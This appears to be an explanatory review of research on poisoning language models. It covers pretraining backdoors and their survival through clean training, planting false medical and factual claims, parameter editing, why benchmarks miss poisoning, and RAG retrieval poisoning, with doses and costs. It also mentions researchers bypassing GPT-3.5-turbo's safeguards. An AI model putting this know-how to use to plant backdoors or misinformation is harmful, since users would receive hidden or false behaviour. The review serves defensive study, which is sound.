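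*Homeopathic Learning (2026)* describes a case in which diluting poisoned data with clean data did matter. The experiments trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer someone named Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough to plant the behaviour and 400 were not. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data weakened the effect as the average number of poisoned examples per batch fell below one. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. Extra clean data seems to help mainly against an attacker who has barely enough poisoned examples.

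When the size of the training set was fixed, increasing the share of poisoned examples first raised the rate of German answers and then lowered it. Adding some clean data can therefore make an attack stronger, so the poisoned share, whether high or low, is a poor guide to the danger.

### What 250 documents can't do

Producing gibberish is one of the simplest behaviours an attacker could teach a model. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and a later experiment suggests that they do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents and tested whether a trigger made the agents issue a fixed command chosen by the attacker.

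With 0.1% of the data poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest model issued the command in response to 20% of prompts that contained a rare trigger string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%. Each rate comes from a single training run, and a prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The comparison isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues tested finished agents while Souly and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining. Still, it suggests that the 250-document figure is specific to an easy behaviour such as producing gibberish.

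The difference matters to anyone trying to get poisoned documents into the training data. Based on Graf and colleagues' figures for pages that accept comments, placing 250 documents would take around 6,300 attempts, while placing 500,000 would take about 12.5 million.

Nobody has shown that the number stays constant for the largest models either. The 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and it was trained on less than a fiftieth as much text as the latest publicly documented models. Developers also train models on more text relative to their size. Olmo 3's pretraining mix works out at about 185 tokens per parameter for its 32-billion-parameter model, whereas Souly and colleagues used at most 40, and only for their two smallest models. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

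*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* similarly notes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action (2026)*, a survey of security threats, is less careful and presents the dependence on the absolute number of poisoned documents as a finding about poisoning in general.

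Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make models produce random tokens after a trigger string that almost nobody would type by accident. They didn't test whether that many web pages could make a chatbot report something false as true. Nothing in the clean data contradicted the link between the trigger and the random tokens, whereas a supplement seller's pages about ashwagandha would have to work without a trigger and compete with everything else in the training data about it.

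Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack came closer, since it changed the models' answers to factual comparisons without needing a trigger. But it used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained, and they didn't test a smaller amount.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Experiments show that further training on clean data can sometimes remove one, so developers don't always have to retrain from scratch, even when the poisoned documents are hard to find. The results vary widely, however.

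Two more studies planted their backdoors during fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training (2026)* poisoned 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time before clean DPO. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training (2026)* examines agents that went through clean supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

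| Backdoor | Where it was planted | Clean training that followed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Up to 100% |
| Harmful requests (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | No consistent increase over clean models |
| Language switching, Pythia (Souly and colleagues) | Resumed pretraining | 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers | Near 0% |
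| Language switching, GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 100 such examples | Below 30% |
| Fixed command, natural trigger, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | 92.7% |
| Refusal backdoor (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*) | Fine-tuning | DPO | No visible effect of the trigger |
| Agent backdoor (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency*) | Fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples | 40% or 49%, depending on model size, down from 100% |

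Some of this variation probably depends on whether the later training corrects the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues showed the model English answers where the backdoor had taught it to answer in German. They meant this to imitate safety training, which shows a model how to refuse harmful requests. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't write such examples for every possibility. The method is therefore more promising against backdoors that undo refusals, because safety training already teaches refusals, than against those that change an answer about a particular supplement.

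The failure of Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request attack fits this explanation, but the team suspected that their models had too little training to learn such a complex behaviour in the first place. The models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

The way a model learned the behaviour also matters. Hu and colleagues compared sample conversations that acted out the backdoor with ordinary documents that stated the rule as a fact. After all the clean training, the backdoor from the conversations worked on 3.2% of prompts and the one from the documents on 92.7%. These figures are for a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, and they again count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The researchers think that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of replying but leave what the model has learned as knowledge untouched. The backdoor from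 the documents barely showed until clean supervised fine-tuning taught the model the conversation format.

In the same experiment, backdoor survival rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2024 that also found backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, though those researchers had planted them by fine-tuning. Neither result shows how a much larger model would behave, but both are reasons not to assume that clean training removes backdoors equally well at every size.

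An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency* reports that a backdoor designed this way kept success rates of 80% and 74% after clean fine-tuning, while the ordinary version fell to 40% and 49%. Some of the backdoor behaviour remained after reinforcement learning.

A backdoor may become harder to find even as it fades. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five poisoned batches near the end of its training and then let it finish on clean text. The attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The model had initially also reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would then have seen nothing unusual.

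Unlike retraining from scratch, clean fine-tuning doesn't require finding the poisoned documents first. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether it has removed the hidden behaviour.

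## Changing what a model states as fact through its training data

A false claim that ashwagandha is harmless is harder to plant than the backdoor that Souly and colleagues created with 250 documents, which makes a model output gibberish when a rare trigger appears in the prompt. The false claim has no such trigger, so it has to become the model's usual answer to a question that medical sites, news stories and forum threads already cover.

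### How true and false text compete

A simple starting point is to assume that a model repeats competing answers about as often as its training data does. If n_false documents make the false claim and n_true documents make the true one, then

P(false answer) ≈ n_false / (n_false + n_true)

If a model gave each answer in proportion to the number of training pages that stated it, 250 planted pages would produce the false answer about 2% of the time against 10,000 accurate pages and 83% of the time against 50. The rate would depend on the attacker's share of the text about that one question, regardless of the size of the whole dataset.

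Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth more than this rule predicts. The experiment trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, a single false rule generated all the errors for each type of problem. The measure was

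share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

where the sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. With the consistent false rule, scores stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, slightly below 50% because the false solutions happened to be shorter. So training gave the truth a small advantage over scattered mistakes and none over a consistent falsehood. One false rule of a different design did lose to the truth, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't identify. These are also small models doing maths, and the work is a single-author preprint.

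Scattered errors are also at a disadvantage because they compete with one another. Suppose half the documents on a question give the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong ones. Each wrong answer then has a probability of 5%, so the right answer is the most likely even in a model with no preference for truth. Krestnikov treats this effect as a flaw in earlier measurements, but it also protects users against honest mistakes, which tend to differ from one another. An attacker can avoid it by repeating a single false claim.

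A model may also pick up cues about which pages are unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that, in a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking whether a page has already contained something false. An attacker could presumably weaken this cue by surrounding one false sentence with accurate ones.

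This suggests that well-covered facts should resist poisoning better than obscure ones. Models already have less knowledge of obscure subjects, as *Head-to-Tail* (2023) also found in most of the fields it tested. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly give the same standard answers to common questions, but warns that they may still retain only the dominant account of a rarely documented fact. Planted pages could easily supply that account. For example, a seller's own pages may be the only ones that discuss a new brand of ashwagandha capsules, even though thousands of pages discuss ashwagandha itself.

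The experimental evidence on this point is mixed. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on true and false versions of 52 facts, such as the square root of 49. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of this text was false, 27–33% when half was false, and more than 55% when nine tenths or more was false. Roughly a quarter to a third of answers matched neither version, so at an even split the correct answer was still somewhat more common than the false one. But answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, the opposite of what the simple account predicts. With only 52 facts, this could reflect the choice of questions.

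*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tests the competition more directly. The researchers further trained two small models on short statements about national capitals, including 465 true statements for each country they targeted. They then added false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per target, each model still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, both ranked the false capital higher every time. The near-even split at 500 fits the frequency rule well, even though the pretraining data must have mentioned these capitals many times. Concentrated recent training seems to have outweighed much of that earlier text. However, the false statements made up 21% to 35% of the new training text, far more than an outsider could realistically plant in a web crawl.

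### Medical falsehoods in the Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller share by simulating an attack on the Pile. Most mentions of medical concepts in that dataset come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, which outsiders can't easily alter, but a significant number come from Common Crawl.

Alber and colleagues targeted terms from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and ran separate experiments on vaccines. They tracked concepts ranging from common ones, such as depression and stroke, to rarely mentioned drugs, and left some unpoisoned for comparison. They used a simple prompt to bypass GPT-3.5-turbo's safeguards and had it write fake research articles that contradicted accepted practice, for instance by playing down the risks of a procedure. They paid less than $100 for 50,000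 articles averaging 600 tokens.

They then trained one clean model and six poisoned ones from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. They also trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on 104.7 billion tokens. The researchers put the articles directly into the training data, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker's text would get past the crawler and filters.

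To judge harm, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a drug's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. Human reviewers read hundreds of passages from poisoned and clean models. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers didn't know which model had produced a passage.

The smallest dose that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a 4-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this dose was a million tokens of vaccine misinformation, or 2,000 articles, and led to a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". That probably means percentage points, because reviewers reading a few hundred passages couldn't have detected a relative rise that small. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this dose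 contained incorrect information, and that the poisoned models also produced more harmful text about medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted.

A very small share of the data had a real but modest effect. Most passages were still acceptable, whereas Souly and colleagues' trigger changed the model's output almost completely. The reviewers also counted any harmful content, which is a looser standard than a seller would have to meet if they needed a model to repeat one particular sentence about one supplement.

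Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies. They instructed the models to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harm, and supplied relevant PubMed abstracts through RAG. They also fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model, with 0.1% false text, on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. The team called the tests rudimentary and noted that the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text. A model with that training might benefit more from a correct source in its context.

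### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The remedy that worked in Alber and colleagues' tests checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as a drug and a disease linked by "may treat". Their graph held 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triplets, which software had extracted from PubMed.

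The check begins with GPT-4 turning the model's answer into triplets. A second model, trained on PubMed searches, then matches each triplet to the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". Finally, the software looks for the resulting triplet in the graph and treats the claim as false if it isn't there.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were actually harmful. The F1 score combines the two figures:

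F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) ≈ 0.857

About one alarm in five was therefore false. On individual triplets the score was lower, at 80.5%.

The method can only check claims that fit the triplet format and concern concepts in the graph. GPT-4 had instructions to leave out vague relationships, so a passage that was misleading in tone or emphasis might yield nothing to check. A true finding too recent for the graph would look false. The graph's size matters less than the kind of relationship it records. A much larger medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health did worse because most of its entries link synonyms, and it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

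The check is particularly unreliable for denials because the graph mostly records positive relationships. Given "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke," the software looks for the positive version, doesn't find it and accepts the denial. That is the right result for aspirin. But a seller might want to plant the false claim that a supplement doesn't damage the liver, and the check would accept it if the graph had no entry linking the supplement to liver damage.

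### Training a model on a world where the claim is true

Other researchers plant false claims in models to test whether developers could control what a model treats as true. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and reports that all treat the claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta assistant model. They implanted 24 false claims one at a time, using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and an equal number of ordinary web pages for every claim. Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

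Researchers tested whether a model merely repeated a false claim or used it like something it had learned normally. After training the model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The false temperature affected its answers to all three tasks. This effect depended on variety in the training documents. Paraphrases of a single text worked nearly as well as varied documents for direct questions about the claim, but much less well for related questions.

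The researchers then told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the implanted claims survived, and the model sometimes tried to persuade the second model. In a separate test on a reasoning model, reasoning for longer made little difference. In one response, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

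Plausibility made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four groups. They also tested whether a simple classifier could use a smaller model's internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Could the classifier identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
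| Plausible false event within the training period | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems but called it false when prompted to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly training implanted the claim. This result is stronger evidence for the expectation about obscure facts than Churina and colleagues' 52 questions, because the training data contained no text contradicting the claims in the first group. "Trials have found no risk from daily use" is also a plausible sentence and would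 probably be among the easier claims to implant.

An attacker doesn't seem to need forged credentials, because crediting the claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference. It did matter that the documents stated the claim directly and didn't contradict one another. The false claims began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens.

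But the set-up was much more favourable to an attack than anything a web publisher could arrange. About half of the text in the main runs asserted a single false claim, and this text came after all the model's other training, so no later round could correct the error. Alber and colleagues' experiment is closer to a real attack in this respect, because the false articles were mixed with other text throughout pretraining.

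Models abandon false claims more easily when they have only read them in a prompt than when they have been trained on them. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a prompt written to be as convincing as possible changed the model's answers on related tasks about as well as training did, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to fix this by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenges the model still abandoned the claims more easily than 25 comparison models did, each trained on one false fact with 10,000 documents.

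### Editing a model's parameters directly

Someone who has a copy of a model can change what it states as fact without using any training documents. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, published in 2024, describes inserting false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's parameters. The team tested 1,025 such facts and found that the model still performed about as well on other biomedical tasks.

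The 1.1% is the share of the model that the attacker rewrote, so it isn't comparable with a share of training data. Someone who can only publish web pages can't rewrite any of the model directly. The danger comes from people who edit an open model and pass it on under a name that sounds trustworthy.

Edits of this kind may also change a model's knowledge less thoroughly than training does. When Slocum and colleagues tried a leading editing method on their more elaborate claims, it often changed one detail and left the rest of the model's knowledge inconsistent with that change. The method is better suited to replacing one name or number with another.

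### Why standard tests miss the damage

Alber and colleagues tested their poisoned models on benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models, including questions from medical licensing exams and a set based on PubMed abstracts. The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the senior author works, calls this unexpected, but a benchmark measures average performance across a whole field, so an attack on a handful of concepts affects few of its questions. One of the tests, on clinical knowledge, has only 272 questions.

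*PoisonForge* (2026) found the same pattern in fine-tuning. It poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data for 12 open models to bias their answers on chosen tasks. In the most vulnerable configuration, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models, yet standard benchmark scores fell by at most one percentage point.

A drop in a benchmark score doesn't prove that a model was poisoned. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false capitals, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 4.39 points. The same amount of training on true capitals lowered the score by only 0.31 points less, a difference within the range of chance, so almost all of the drop came from the narrow extra training.

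Asking a model directly about a suspected fact catches some poisoning, but Tian and Rizoiu found that the model's answer is a poor predictor of what happens when a later decision depends on that fact. They built a guessing game in which a program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and chooses the card that best fits the answers. Because the program always follows the same rule, its picks can differ only if the model's answers differ.

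Eight models were each trained on 1,000 false statements per capital. When asked directly, they preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, the program chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on matching true statements. Overall accuracy fell by up to 26.4 points, so much of the harm came from choosing a city that was neither the true capital nor the planted one.

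Some facts that an auditor would have passed also led to switched choices in the games. At the lower dose of 500 statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for some countries, but those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one.

Correcting the facts didn't always correct the decisions that depended on them. In one experiment, researchers replaced the true statements in the training data with false ones, then trained the models on the true ones. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Clean models that went through the same correction reached 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, poisoned models reached 82.7% after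 correction. The severe failure may therefore be specific to models whose earlier training included only the false statements, and the evidence for it comes from three runs of a single model.

Tian and Rizoiu's other case used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Actually, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers added 100 passages from the posts to a small model's further training, making up 1.76% of the text, and then asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires. Its answers presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 cases, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

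Only seven of those 15 answers gave the false figure of 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed the other eight. Some of the others mentioned 13 or 133 arrests. A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to the false story in about 60% of answers, even when they gave the correct figure of 24. Passages that described charges never led to it. Someone checking a model for a planted claim about a supplement would likewise need to look for answers that generally imply the supplement is safe, as well as for the exact sentence.

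### Whether the number or the share of false documents matters

The amounts of planted text in these experiments vary enormously.

| Experiment | Planted text (tokens) | Share of that round's training text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Random text after a trigger |
| Vaccine misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | About 1 million | 0.001% | More harmful passages |
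| False comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 million | 0.1% | Changed answers to factual comparisons |
| Synthetic documents (Slocum and colleagues) | 1 to 5 million | About half in the main runs | False claim begins to take hold |
| Bushfire posts (Tian and Rizoiu) | 4,500 | 1.76% | False story in 15 of 36 answers |

Neither the amount nor the share of poisoned text predicts the effect by itself. The bushfire posts needed the least text by far, probably because the model was small and was trained on them in a short final round. Alber and colleagues' million tokens is only about 2.4 times the amount used in the gibberish attack, but if the share is what matters, the gap grows with the size of the model. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Alber and colleagues' share of 0.001% would be 2.6 million of those, about six times the amount in Souly and colleagues'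 250 documents.

The latest publicly documented models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, so a 0.001% share would be 140 to 360 million tokens, or 280,000 to 720,000 articles of 500 tokens each, the length Alber and colleagues' figures imply. If only the number of articles mattered, and not their share, 2,000 might still be enough. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment aimed at a random page in the crawl has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker would therefore have to try about 1.5 million pages to place 2,000 texts, and roughly 215 to 550 million to place 280,000 to 720,000. Even 1.5 million may be too low, because few comment sections would accept a 500-token text.

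Alber and colleagues assumed that an attack's effect depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, or 20 times as many for 20 times the data. They didn't test this assumption on a larger dataset.

For factual claims, no known published experiment separates the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share of the training data, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors. Churina and colleagues increased the number and share together, and Alber and colleagues likewise varied the amount of false data by changing its percentage.

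The effect of a planted claim may depend on the false documents' share of the pages about the same subject, rather than their share of the whole dataset. Adding a billion pages about football gives a model no evidence about ashwagandha, so it shouldn't do much to weaken a planted claim about ashwagandha. In that respect, factual claims would behave like backdoors. Adding a thousand accurate pages about ashwagandha should weaken the claim considerably. Larger crawls usually add both kinds of page, and popular subjects gain more accurate pages than obscure ones. An experiment could test this by holding the false documents constant and varying only the true documents on the same question.

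## Why models repeat false documents they are given

A planted page about ashwagandha is one of thousands on the subject in a training set, but a model in a RAG system usually reads only a handful of passages per question. A page that makes up a millionth of the document store can therefore be a fifth of what the model reads before it answers.

### How a RAG system picks the passages

The operator of a RAG system first splits its documents into short passages. A program called an encoder converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train encoders to produce similar vectors for texts about similar things. When a user asks a question, the system converts it into a vector too, and scores every stored passage by how well it matches. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as

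S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Q is the question, T is a passage, f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same program), and Sim measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice for Sim is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The system takes the k passages with the highest scores, often five, and puts them into the model's input with the question and an instruction to use them. The model then writes its answer.

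In this invented example, each vector has only three numbers. The question "Is ashwagandha safe to take every day?" has the vector (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), and the system gives the model the two best passages, so k = 2.

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forum thread about people's experiences with ashwagandha | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.88 |
| Medical reference page that warns of liver injury | (0.6, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.83 |
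| Retailer's product description | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.74 |
| Planted page claiming that daily use carries no risk | (0.7, 0.65, 0.3) | 0.98 |

The medical page, for instance, scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.83. Before anyone plants the last page, the model reads the forum thread and the medical page. Afterwards it reads the planted page and the forum thread, so it does not receive the liver warning.

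The similarity calculation does not depend on whether a passage is true. A page that warns of liver damage and a page that denies it cover the same topic, so they tend to get similar vectors. The planted page ranks higher because it addresses only the question, while the medical page also covers doses and drug interactions.

### When a passage contradicts learned knowledge

If the model learned about the liver warning in training, the planted page contradicts what it learned. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, calls this a context-memory conflict. Passages can also contradict each other when none of them was planted. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search on vitamin D that returns a 2010 guideline of 400 units a day and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800.

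Models are usually right to follow the passage they are given. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that GPT-4o answered 47% of the study's questions correctly from learned knowledge alone and 94% when it also had a correct passage. For questions about recent news, the figures were 9% and 97%. A model that ignored every document that contradicted its learned knowledge would lose most of this benefit.

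Wu and colleagues tested how well models tell the two situations apart. They built 1,294 questions from drug reference pages, Olympic records, news stories and Wikipedia, and paired each question with a passage that contained the answer. They changed the answer in the passage by varying amounts. A dose could become anything from a tenth to ten times its true value, a year could move by up to a century, and a name could change slightly or become absurd. Six models answered each question twice, once from learned knowledge alone and once with a passage.

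| Model | Gave the passage's answer when the passage was wrong and the model had been right | Gave the passage's answer when the passage was right and the model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct passages equally often, but GPT-4o repeated false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. So a model can benefit from retrieval without being as easy to mislead as GPT-4o.

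Models were less likely to adopt the passage's answer when they were more confident in their original answer and when the passage was further from the truth. Confidence was measured by the probability a model gave to the words of its original answer. For every additional 10 percentage points of probability, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to switch to the passage's answer, depending on the subject. In an example of the second effect, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o switched to 45 mg when the passage gave that dose, but stayed with 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained false claims into a model.

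When Wu and colleagues added four related documents alongside the false passage, GPT-4o's rate of repeating the false answer fell from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's fell from 29% to 24%. However, the added documents also lowered Claude Opus's accuracy with a correct passage from 94% to 84%. GPT-4 also followed passages less when prompted to use its own judgement than when prompted to rely strictly on the text.

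Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction, which compares the model's confidence in its two answers and keeps the one that ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. They caution that the dataset contains far more false passages than a real system would receive, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

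### Which of two passages a model follows

*ClashEval* set one passage against the model's learned knowledge. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, set passages against each other. They collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real web pages arguing for each answer. For the Llama 2 model, this left 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model's answer agreed with it:

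WR(p_yes, q) = E[ 1( f(p_yes, p_no, q) = yes ) ]

Here f is the model's answer to question q, 1(…) equals 1 when that answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the opposing paragraphs. Models can be biased towards whichever paragraph comes first, so the researchers tested each pair of paragraphs in both orders.

Relevance to the question predicted the win rate better than any feature of style. In four of the five models, all but GPT-4, paragraphs whose vectors were closer to the question's won more often. The researchers then edited the paragraphs to test cause and effect. Adding scientific references or information, or making the tone more objective, either had no effect or slightly lowered a paragraph's win rate. Adding a line at the top to identify the question the text was about raised the win rate substantially.

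An attacker benefits from making a false document closely match the question, because retrieval software favours such text and so, apparently, did most of these models when they had to choose between passages. Asking a model to rate a paragraph's persuasiveness wouldn't reveal this preference, because the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models chose.

The study's design and its use of models from 2023 limit what we can conclude from it. Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied text, so the models had less opportunity to draw on what they had learned in training. They also left out web addresses and publication dates, so a model couldn't give a health agency's page more weight than a blog unless the text itself revealed the source.

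### Tests on newer models

Newer models still follow a single false sentence almost every time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one confident false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about the makers and genres of creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In four of the five models tested, it made little difference whether the question was about something famous or obscure.

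Models followed the false sentence less often when it was presented as a new source contradicting an answer they had already given in the conversation. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. How well known the subject was now affected the results in all five models. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer in 84.6% of cases on obscure subjects and 53.8% on well-known ones. Instructions had an even larger effect. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

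These figures may be higher than GPT-4o's 61% in *ClashEval* because the tests differed, not because models have become easier to mislead. Wu and colleagues included absurd falsehoods in *ClashEval*, and much of their text came from real passages with one fact swapped. Jeripity Venkata argues that such swaps leave clues, because the rest of the passage still fits the original fact. That would explain why two earlier studies got different results. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in 2021 and found that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues had a model write fluent false passages and found that models followed them about 96% of the time. The 96% figure is more relevant to attacks, because an attacker can write a whole passage to fit the false claim.

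The new results come from a preprint by one independent researcher. The prompts had no system instructions like those developers give their assistants. They also gave the model only a single sentence and no conflicting source, so it had little basis for rejecting the claim.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter 2,250 passages in four ways, such as swapping a name or moving a date, and then answer questions from them.

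| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy with altered passages |
|---|---|
| No passage at all | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 63.0% |
| RAG with step-by-step reasoning | 63.7% |
| RAG with an instruction to override passages that conflict with established facts | 73.5% |
| RAG with a five-step comparison of the passage's answer and the model's own | 78.1% |

Reasoning by itself added almost nothing to accuracy, and on three Claude models it lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. A model can reason carefully from a false premise, and the gains came only when the prompt told it to look for a conflict. The altered passages evidently still contained useful material, since the model did worse without them. When Chen and colleagues supplied passages asserting popular misconceptions, as a deliberate worst case, ordinary RAG got only 15% of answers right.

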